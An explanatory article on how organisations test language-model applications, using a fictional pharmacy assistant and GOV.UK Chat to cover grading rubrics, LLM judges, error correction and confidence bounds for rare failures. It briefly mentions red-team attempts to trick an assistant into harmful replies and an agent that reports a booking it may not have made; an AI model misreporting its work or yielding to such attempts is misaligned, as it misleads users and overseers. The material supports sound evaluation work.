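# How deployers test language model applications before and after launch

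## What deployers build and what they test

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Training one takes more money, computing power and expertise than most organisations have, so a few companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models and sell access to them. Many other companies and public bodies use these models to build products, including assistants that answer customers' questions, tools that summarise documents, and agents, which carry out tasks like issuing refunds as well as producing text.

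The developer is the organisation that trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer, which some companies call the "operator", is the organisation that builds or runs a product on a developer's model. The application is that product, including every part of the system that users interact with. Users are the people who ask it questions and make requests, whether they are customers, citizens or the deployer's own staff.

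GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. Its developer is Anthropic, and its users are people with the GOV.UK app on their phones. The deployer is the Government Digital Service, the team behind the GOV.UK website. The application draws only on guidance that GOV.UK already publishes, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Deployers also build products that are less like a question-and-answer service. In interviews with 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) heard about software that transcribes clinical conversations, where an error could reverse a diagnosis, and educational platforms that generate personalised maths stories.

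The EU's AI Act divides the parties differently. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its authority, and "operator" covers everyone in the chain, including importers and distributors. A company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model may therefore count as a provider in EU law. The wider sense of "deployer" is more useful for discussing testing, because whoever chooses the instructions, documents and tools around the model can also test the result.

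### Inside an application

Suppose an online pharmacy has put an assistant on its website. (The pharmacy and every figure about it are made up.) A parent asks the assistant how much of a children's painkiller to give a four-year-old. The message passes through several components before a reply appears. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual ones. "LLM" stands for large language model.

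An input filter screens the message and may block it or remove personal details. A retrieval component searches the pharmacy's documents, such as medicine leaflets, for relevant passages. The model then receives those passages, the parent's message and the system prompt, which contains the pharmacy's standing instructions. An output filter checks the draft reply. Many applications also have tools, functions that the model can call to look up an order or request a repeat prescription. The final component is the interface, the chat window with its warnings and links.

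GOV.UK Chat has more components than this outline covers. The team first uses data about each page to favour authoritative, current guidance, and splits pages into sections that keep their headings. The search matches questions to pages by meaning, then re-ranks the results with weights for each type of document. A router classifies messages so that greetings, requests for personal advice and tax questions are handled differently. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model responds, and another checks its answers. The team also cut the introduction for new users to three messages, which explain what the service is for, why users should double-check answers and how it uses their conversations.

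An application can be dangerous even when its model works correctly. Suppose a parent asks about a child's dose and retrieval returns the leaflet for the adult tablet. The model summarises the leaflet accurately, the output filter finds nothing offensive or private, and the parent reads the wrong dose. Or the input filter might block every message containing the word "overdose", including those from customers who urgently need a reply. A developer's tests of the model alone would catch neither fault.

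Conversely, IMDA notes that an application may give a correct answer even though it retrieved irrelevant documents, and the fault stays hidden until another question exposes it. IMDA therefore recommends testing the whole application as a closed box and testing its components, either in isolation or by switching one off and watching what changes.

An agent's reply is poor evidence of what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking; the tester has to check the database to see whether the reservation exists. The pharmacy would have to do the same for repeat prescriptions.

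Testing only the complete system can make failures hard to trace. Some of the practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had plenty of results but could not use them to improve their products, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval or the model. Nineteen interviews are not enough to establish how common this is, but the problem these practitioners described is why deployers need component tests as well, even though users only encounter the complete system.

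The developer would lack the information to do this work instead. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier research finding that developers do not know how customers use their model unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information back. The developer's tests still help. IMDA treats them as evidence of how likely a given problem is, but warns that a deployer who trains the model further on its own examples may erode the developer's safeguards.

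### The usual order of testing

Deployers begin testing before anyone outside the organisation has seen the application. In an offline test, staff run the application on prepared inputs, without affecting real users. A test case consists of an input and whatever a grader needs to judge the response. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* recommends a few hundred test cases, including awkward ones with missing or wrong information. Staff run them all, read every reply, list the errors and write correct answers by hand. They automate the checking only after this, using ordinary code for simple rules, such as whether the reply contains an email address, and a second language model to judge the rest. The column describes the reading stage as laborious and often skipped, but indispensable.

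IMDA asks each organisation to set its own threshold for launch before the tests start. It gives no universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool and a general enquiry service need different levels of accuracy.

Cautious deployers release an application in stages, and GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented example. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes three internal phases in which colleagues from across government tried to break the system, followed by a test with a dozen users and a private pilot with 1,000 invited users. Two public pilots came later. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 23,838 questions from 10,136 users in the web pilot and 2,670 questions from 641 users in the app pilot. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot, and the team reviewed the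 answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. The assistant appeared in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked it more than 15,000 questions, and it had performed about as well as in the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The accuracy score rose from 76% to 90% over this period. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The remaining 10% therefore combines incomplete answers with any serious errors, and outsiders cannot separate them. The result gave the team confidence, but the Government Digital Service did not publish a pass mark with the pilot findings or the launch announcement, so readers do not know what result would have stopped the launch.

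After launch, the deployer can check live traffic, meaning what real users send to the application. Real questions vary more than prepared ones, so MIT Sloan Management Review advises deployers to log every interaction, examine the logs regularly and turn new kinds of question into test cases. GOV.UK Chat has automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. Anthropic points out that these checks catch a problem only after it has reached a user.

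Deployers rerun the offline tests after every significant change, such as when the pharmacy rewords its system prompt or adds new leaflets, or when the developer replaces the model with a newer one. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it could move to new models as they became available, which makes retesting part of ordinary operation. Anthropic claims that teams with automated tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and gains from quick upgrades, but its reasoning is sound, because a deployer needs a fixed set of cases to compare the old version with the new.

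### Three questions

Deployers use tests to answer three different questions, and a result that settles one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

A single instance is enough to show that a failure can happen. If one tester gets the assistant to recommend an adult dose for a child, the pharmacy can start looking for the cause. Much of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make an application fail, aims to find such instances. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the failure can't happen, partly because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on a task three times out of four will pass three runs in a row about 42% of the time. A tester who stopped after three runs would therefore often miss a fault that affects one user in four.

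To check whether a change made things worse, the deployer runs the same cases before and after it and looks for regressions, things that worked before and now work less well. The cases can be past failures and known hard spots, and need not resemble everyday use. Anthropic advises that an application should pass nearly all of them. A small collection can be enough early on, when each change tends to have a large, visible effect, and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start.

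A failure rate is the share of real uses in which a defined failure occurs. To estimate it, the deployer counts the failures in a set of cases that has the same mix as real use.

Mixing up these questions produces numbers that look like failure rates but aren't. If red-teamers break the pharmacy's assistant in 30 of 50 attempts, the 60% reflects their skill and persistence, and customers with ordinary questions may hardly ever trigger the fault. Mixing up the questions can also make an application look safer than it is. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate or harmful response during its two pilots, and it reports that the safeguards stopped all of them. That is good evidence about the attacks the team recognised, but the count would miss any attack that succeeded unnoticed, and it doesn't measure how often an honest question about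 benefits gets a wrong answer.

### What the pharmacy needs to know

The pharmacy's assistant has one million conversations a month, and its serious failure is giving wrong dosage advice. The managers set their tolerance, the highest failure rate they will accept, at 1 such conversation in 10,000, or 100 a month. They chose it before testing so that they would not be tempted to loosen it after a disappointing result. This tolerance is strict compared with an accuracy score of 90%, but it would still allow 1,200 customers a year to receive wrong dosage advice.

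Commonly recommended test sets are far too small to measure a rate this low. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and tells deployers to put more effort into unusual cases as the risk rises. With 200 realistic conversations, the pharmacy would very probably see no wrong doses, even if the true rate were several times its tolerance. Sets of that size are meant to expose common faults, and they can do that well.

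For the managers to say credibly that the assistant is within their tolerance, five conditions have to hold:

1. The graders recognise failures. Whoever or whatever checks the conversations, be it a pharmacist, a program or a language model, has to notice when a dose is wrong. Each wrong dose that slips past lowers the measured rate without making anyone safer.
2. The sample is large enough. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will rarely appear in a few hundred of them.
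3. The sample resembles real use. Neatly worded questions about well-known medicines would give a flattering result if real customers misspell drug names, leave out a child's age or ask about three products at once.
4. The staff can do the work. The pharmacy needs people who can define a wrong dose, build the test, examine the doubtful cases and interpret the numbers, and they need time for it.
5. The deployer would report the result whichever way it came out. If the managers would publish a good figure and bury a bad one, an outsider learns little from seeing the good one.

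Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. The pharmacy could grade a million conversations and learn nothing useful if its grader accepts wrong doses. It could also hire excellent pharmacists and still miss failures because they read too few conversations. GOV.UK Chat's quiet launch brought in more than 15,000 questions in seven weeks. A failure affecting one answer in 10,000 would have appeared there once or twice, and somebody would have had to check every answer to be confident of finding it.

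## Deciding whether an answer is a failure

Before the pharmacy can count wrong doses, its staff have to agree on what a wrong dose is. Van der Maden and colleagues separate three decisions that teams often treat as one: what quality matters, how to measure it, and what result is good enough. At the pharmacy, the quality is safe dosage advice. A pharmacist could measure it by comparing each conversation with the medicine's leaflet, and the standard is the tolerance of 1 conversation in 10,000.

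A team can settle one of these three decisions and believe it has settled them all. Suppose the pharmacy's dashboard shows an average helpfulness score of 4.3 out of 5. The managers have a measurement, but they still don't know whether a fluent answer with the wrong dose would count as helpful, or whether 4.3 is enough to launch. Writing down each decision separately also makes it harder to hide a missed target. Without a record of the old definition of a failure, managers can narrow it until the failure rate drops, and nobody will notice.

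### A definition for the pharmacy

"Accurate" is too vague to grade. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends breaking such words into properties that somebody can check, for example that every number matches the source document and that the application declines to answer when its sources are insufficient. The pharmacy's definition could start like this:

> A conversation fails if a customer who followed the assistant's advice would take or give a medicine in an amount, at an interval or for a length of time that the current leaflet does not allow for the person described.

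A parent might mention that her four-year-old has already had a cold remedy containing the same painkiller. If the assistant gives the correct dose for the child's age but doesn't warn her against combining the two, every number in the reply matches the leaflet and the child still gets too much. A pharmacist who compared only the numbers would pass this conversation, so the definition should also say that a missing warning is a failure if the warning would have changed what the customer took. Forgetting to mention that the bottle should stay in a cool place is not a failure under this rule.

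A refusal is harder to classify. A customer about to board a train asks how long he must wait before his next tablet, and the assistant tells him to consult a pharmacist. This avoids giving him a wrong dose but doesn't help him. If the pharmacy ignored refusals, the assistant could reach a failure rate of zero by refusing every question about medicines. If the pharmacy counted them as wrong doses, frequent refusals would make the rarer, more dangerous wrong doses hard to see. The pharmacy should count unnecessary refusals separately and probably accept a much higher rate of them. But if a parent reports that a child has swallowed half a bottle of medicine, a reply that doesn't direct her to emergency help could do as much harm as a wrong dose, and the pharmacy should treat it as seriously.

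A conversation fails if the customer gives no age and the assistant quotes the adult dose without asking, because the patient may be a child. It also fails if the assistant gives a wrong dose and corrects it two messages later, since the customer may have closed the window by then.

### Program checks

Ordinary code is the cheapest grader. To check dosages, a program could search each reply for a medicine's name, an amount and an interval, look up the permitted values for the customer's age in a table that the pharmacists maintain, and flag any mismatch. The program always gives the same result for the same reply and can run on every conversation.

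The program will also miss a lot, because "The same again this evening" contains no number, and neither does a reply that leaves out the cold remedy. When it can't find a dose, it should report "unknown", because counting such replies as passes would hide the conversations that a person needs to review. Some useful checks don't need a known right answer. Commey describes metamorphic testing, in which the tester asks the same thing in different words and looks for inconsistent replies. If "my daughter is 4" and "my four-year-old girl" produce different doses, at least one of the doses is suspect.

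Code can't check whether a summary is faithful to its source, as MIT Sloan Management Review points out, but LLM judges and human graders cost far more. Commey gives rough prices from earlier studies for grading 1,000 answers: about a cent for exact-match code, $10 to $50 for an LLM judge and over $1,000 for people. At those prices, grading the pharmacy's million conversations from one month would cost $10,000 to $50,000 with a judge and over $1 million with people.

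### People with a rubric

A rubric is a document of grading instructions, with the definition of a failure, rulings on hard cases, and examples of conversations that pass and fail. Two pharmacists read each conversation separately with the leaflet open and record a verdict and a reason. They then compare notes, a third pharmacist settles the disputes, and any new ruling goes into the rubric.

That last step causes trouble because people discover what they care about by reading outputs, so their standards change as they work. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) credits Shankar and colleagues with naming this "criteria drift" and criticises grading tools that expect users to state every criterion in advance. A pharmacist who first notices the cold-remedy problem in conversation 300 has probably passed similar cases in the first 299.

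Graders don't necessarily become more accurate with experience. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people grading chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve. They merged criteria that the instructions kept separate, sometimes gave a positive score with a negative comment, and found answers more credible when they cited several references. An answer that gives the wrong dose might therefore seem more credible if it includes several links.

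One way to correct for changes in graders' standards is to mix some old, unchanged conversations into every new batch. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used this method with people who rated research ideas in two waves. It included control ideas in both waves, measured how much each person's ratings of them had changed, and subtracted that change from the person's later ratings. The pharmacy could do the same with 50 old conversations. If its pharmacists now fail more of them than they did in March, stricter grading accounts for some of any apparent rise in wrong doses.

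When people look for something that rarely appears, they answer "no" more often and miss more of the real cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives the example of spotting rare abnormal blood cells. Similarly, a pharmacist who has just read 900 good conversations may be more likely to miss a bad one. Adding a second pharmacist helps less than one might expect, because graders who work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes.

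### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing the rubric and the conversation, and returns a verdict. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends also including a correct answer for comparison, which for the pharmacy would be the relevant passage of the leaflet. Without it, the judge has to rely on what its model learned about medicines in training.

Failures can be misclassified or missed if the rubric has no category for them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its built-in judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a batch of 100 simulated conversations, the automatic pass/fail gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Over 220 conversations, the judge's notes mentioned a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or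 with confirming the order. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and the gate did not use its scores anyway. The rubric also had no category for allergens, although one simulated customer realised halfway through that she was allergic to dairy and told the agent to confirm her order regardless.

The numbers won't apply to the pharmacy because they come from one application, and the test conversations included more than the usual share of the long, tangled exchanges that the judge handled worst. The design lessons should still apply. The pharmacy's judge needs a specific question about dosage, it has to grade the whole conversation because the child's age may come four messages before the dose, and its flags have to reach somebody who can act on them.

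Even a specific question may influence the verdict less than its author hopes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, and reversed the grading criterion while leaving the conversation and the reply unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of replies from the model Gemma and 32.2% of replies from LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but such faults are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The test is easy to copy. The pharmacy, for example, could reverse its dosage rule and check whether the verdicts reverse too.

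Researchers have also found that some judges favour whichever of two answers comes first, some favour longer answers, and some favour text from their own model. Testers can test for these biases by swapping the order, padding a reply with empty sentences, and trying a judge from a different developer. Comparing one judge with another is a weaker check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges can agree with one another while increasingly disagreeing with human judgement, for instance because they all prefer fluent answers to accurate ones.

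The pharmacy therefore needs conversations that its own experts have labelled. A random sample won't contain enough failures, because at a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 conversations would include about one. The pharmacists can add past failures, or take good answers and alter the dose, although a planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one. They should also keep some labelled conversations away from whoever writes the judge's prompt. Otherwise that person will adjust the prompt until it fits those cases, and the measured agreement will be higher than the judge's agreement with the experts on new conversations.

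Raw agreement is a poor measure for a rare failure. If 0.1% of conversations contain a wrong dose, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the pharmacists 99.9% of the time. A judge that catches 90% of wrong doses and mistakenly flags 1% of good conversations is more useful, but agrees with them only 99.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two people who graded 80 of the coffee conversations for Zhang and colleagues agreed on 90% of them. Chance alone would have given 74%, so kappa was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is an improvement, but it still combines two kinds of mistake, so the pharmacy should report them separately, as a catch rate (the share of real failures that the judge flags) and a false-flag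 rate (the share of good conversations that it flags).

Both rates apply only to a particular judge model with a particular prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the application from a change in its judge, simulates judge drift by swapping in a smaller model or by telling the same model to choose the lower score when two scores seem equally justified. Either change could move the pharmacy's failure rate even if the assistant stayed the same, so the pharmacy has to measure its judge again whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

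### From flags to a failure rate

Suppose that 0.1% of the pharmacy's conversations really do contain a wrong dose, which is ten times its tolerance. The judge has the catch rate of 90% and the false-flag rate of 1% just described. Over 100,000 conversations the results would be:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good conversation | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
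| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of conversations, but only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are real failures. Treating the flag rate as the failure rate would overstate the number of failures nearly elevenfold.

The same calculation applies at Pinterest. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. They calculate that if that share is 0.1%, a false-flag rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They write their prompts mainly to reduce false flags, as long as the catch rate stays acceptable.

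The correction starts from the fact that every flag is either a failure that the judge caught or a good conversation that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the pharmacy's numbers, the formula gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.089% / 89% = 0.1%. This is exactly right because the example gives the judge's true error rates.

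In practice the pharmacy would have to estimate them. If it estimates a false-flag rate of 0.9% from its labelled set when the real rate is 1.0%, the formula gives (1.089% − 0.9%) / (90% − 0.9%), or 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If it estimates 1.1%, the result is slightly below zero, which is impossible. The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one can be larger than the difference itself. To estimate a false-flag rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the pharmacists would need to label about 38,000 good conversations.

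Checking against the pharmacy's actual tolerance is harder still. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a tolerance for failures into a threshold for flags, then tighten the threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In a month of one million conversations, a perfect assistant would receive 10,000 flags from this judge and an assistant exactly at the tolerance would receive 10,089, so the decision to launch would depend on a difference of 89 flags. Even with a tolerance of 25%, in the example that Feng and colleagues plot with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, every practical method did worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

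Correcting for a judge's errors works for common failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did. The corrected intervals can be about ten percentage points wide, which is tolerable for an accuracy score near 70% but far too wide to check a failure tolerance of 0.01%. The formula also can't give a useful estimate when the judge raises no flags, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the batch in which people confirmed 23 defects.

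Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to correct for the judge's mistakes. Experts label a sample, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is the judge's failure rate on the large set, plus the gap between the experts' rate and the judge's rate on the sample. This avoids estimating the judge's two error rates, but Lee and colleagues show that it goes wrong if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the large set, as they would be if the pharmacy added known failures to the sample. The older formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

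A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, on biology questions from a public benchmark. One judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Reusing labels across models could then produce an apparently confident result that the better model was worse. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, held up better in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs new labels for each model. When the pharmacy adopts a new model, the pharmacists should expect to label again.

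Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address the shortage of labels by restricting the judge's error rates to the range that the labelled data make plausible. In their tests, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. Both improvements are far smaller than the pharmacy needs.

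The judge would help little, if at all, in estimating a rare failure rate. Suppose the pharmacists read a random sample of conversations and the judge grades an unlimited number for free. With the older formula, the pharmacists would have to read over twelve times as many conversations as they would if they ignored the judge and counted the failures in their sample. PPI++ at its best would save them about 7% of the reading. This fits what Lee and colleagues found: a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over people when about half the answers are wrong. None of the seven judges they tried beat human labelling alone on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of model answers, though one did on an easier benchmark.

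The judge is much better at finding failures than at counting them. A pharmacist finds a wrong dose in about 1 in 12 of the conversations the judge flags, compared with 1 in 1,000 conversations picked at random.

### When the experts disagree

All of these corrections treat the experts' verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume experts either agree or have an accepted way to settle disagreements. But pharmacists do disagree, and a sceptic could reasonably say that there is no "true" rate of wrong doses.

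In the coffee study, two people graded 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so the defect rate is 10% if both have to agree and 20% if either verdict is enough. In 7 of the 8 disputed conversations, one grader had missed a real defect that the other caught, so a discussion would settle most of the disagreement.

When a failure is rare, disputed cases can outnumber clear ones. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations contain a dose that every pharmacist would call wrong, and another 200 contain one that some would accept, perhaps because the leaflet and current clinical practice differ. The failure rate is then between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on who grades, even though the pharmacists agree on 99.8% of conversations. Collecting more conversations won't narrow that range. The pharmacy can narrow it by stating in its rubric whether doses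 of the disputed type count as failures, or it can publish both figures and explain the difference.

Some apparent judge errors are the same kind of dispute. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's policy specialists review false flags, they rarely find harmless posts; most are borderline under the policy. Pinterest still counts these flags as errors, because the metric has to follow the written policy, and uses them to refine the prompt.

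Experts' plain mistakes can also distort the failure rate, and some are much harder to correct than others. If a pharmacist reviews 100,000 conversations with a true failure rate of 0.1%, wrongly failing 1 good conversation in 1,000 roughly doubles the measured rate. A colleague can correct this by rereading only the 200 or so conversations that the pharmacist failed. Finding the wrong doses that the pharmacist missed means rereading the nearly 100,000 conversations marked as good.

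## How many tests it takes to bound a rare failure

Suppose the pharmacy has perfect graders. Its staff run 300 realistic conversations through the assistant, a pharmacist reads every one, and none contains a wrong dose. The measured failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be far above the managers' tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If the assistant gave a wrong dose in 1 conversation in 1,000, a set of 300 would contain no wrong doses about 74% of the time.

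To work out how high the rate could be, assume that every conversation has the same chance p of failing and that the result of one has no effect on another. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 2%, 300 tests would all pass only about 0.2% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At 0.5% they would all pass 22% of the time, and a clean result would surprise nobody. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would happen exactly 5% of the time:

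(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. For n tests, the bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is approximately 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations. After 60 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as about 5%.

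The 95% means that if many deployers calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rates. The interval that most people learn in a statistics course, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't guarantee this here. With no failures the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, and a dashboard that displays "0% ± 0%" is using the wrong formula. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap and Student's interval, two other common methods, have the same problem.

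### When some tests fail

If the pharmacists do find wrong doses, they can use the Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934. It applies the same reasoning to k failures: the upper bound is the rate at which n tests would produce k failures or fewer exactly 5% of the time. In symbols, p solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0 only one term remains, and it is the formula above. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the answer. Many statistics packages print a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Its upper end with no failures is about 3.7/n, so the two kinds of bound are easy to confuse.

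| Wrong doses found | Upper bound after 300 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Reading time at 3 minutes per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 | 1.57% | 47,400 | 2,370 hours |
| 2 | 2.08% | 63,000 | 3,150 hours |
| 3 | 2.56% | 77,500 | 3,875 hours |

Reading 30,000 conversations would occupy one pharmacist full time for about 40 weeks, if nothing goes wrong.

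If the assistant's true rate of wrong doses is 1 in 20,000, half the tolerance, it will probably still fail, because 30,000 tests come out clean only 22% of the time. For the assistant to have a four-in-five chance of passing at that rate, the pharmacy would have to read about 194,000 conversations and allow up to 12 wrong doses, which would take nearly 10,000 hours. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass the 30,000-test version 74% of the time. This problem predates language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk of AI agents, cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini for the point that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials.

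The staff also have to fix the number of tests before they start. Suppose they plan 30,000, find one wrong dose, and carry on to 47,400 because the table allows one failure at that size. This gives them two chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly at the tolerance, the assistant will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension raises that percentage. If they repair the fault instead, the earlier tests were run on a different version of the assistant, so strictly the count starts again.

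Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a method that treats testing as a bet and lets testers look at the results after every test and stop when they like. A simplified version for the pharmacy starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes half the current sum on each conversation, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. A clean conversation adds 0.005% to the sum, and a wrong dose roughly halves it. If the true rate is at or above the tolerance, the chance that the sum ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, so the staff can stop and claim that the rate is below the tolerance as soon as it does. They would need about 59,900 clean tests, plus 13,900 for each wrong dose, so this method takes about twice as many tests as the fixed plan.

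Li and colleagues use their version for a different quantity, the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure the testers have not seen before. They applied it to records of real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. It took 3,045 sessions on average to get that chance below 10%. The pharmacy needs to know this chance too, because a bound on wrong doses doesn't cover other failures, such as revealing one customer's prescriptions to another.

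### Near-copies

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but staff who need 1,000 test cases rarely write 1,000 different questions. They might write 100 templates, such as "How much [medicine] can I give my [age]-year-old?", and fill in each one ten ways. If the assistant handles one variant correctly, it will probably handle the other nine too, so they add little information.

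Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. With m variants per template and a correlation of ρ between variants of the same template,

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the variants succeed and fail independently, and 1 if they all pass or all fail together. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 cases provide as much information as 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures therefore rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%.

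The formula is only an approximation when no test fails, and the pharmacy cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because that requires seeing how failures cluster. It could estimate ρ from failures in earlier versions. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count each template as one test, which gives 100 tests and a bound of 3%.

Clusters like this turn up in published data. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) collected 47,880 responses from four models, but all came from 399 original prompts, each in six languages and under five conditions. In their main regression, they grouped responses by prompt, because treating them as independent would have understated the error. When a Telugu speaker checked 320 of the automatic labels, four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

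A thousand runs of one question measure the failure rate on that question, and a thousand runs of a fixed bank of 32 questions measure the rate on that bank. Neither is the failure rate among customers, and *Scoring What Matters* treats the three as separate quantities. If the pharmacy can grade 1,000 conversations, it will learn the most about its customers from 1,000 different questions.

### Whose questions the tests contain

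Suppose 2% of the pharmacy's customers ask about two products at once, and the assistant gets the dose wrong in 1 of every 40 of these conversations. That makes 500 wrong doses a month, five times the tolerance. If the staff who write the test cases always ask about one product at a time, all 30,000 tests will pass, and running 30,000 more like them won't reveal the problem. The calculation is correct for one-product questions but doesn't measure the risk to customers who ask about two.

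A bound applies only to the kind of input in the sample, so the pharmacy needs a random sample of what customers will ask. Staff can't write this sample themselves, because they would include only the questions that occur to them.

Difficult questions have the opposite bias and are no better for predicting a rate. Researchers at OpenAI compared the two approaches (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had a new model write a replacement, and counted each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the model's release, they counted again in real use. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour had changed by at least half, the replayed conversations had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past predicted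 the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

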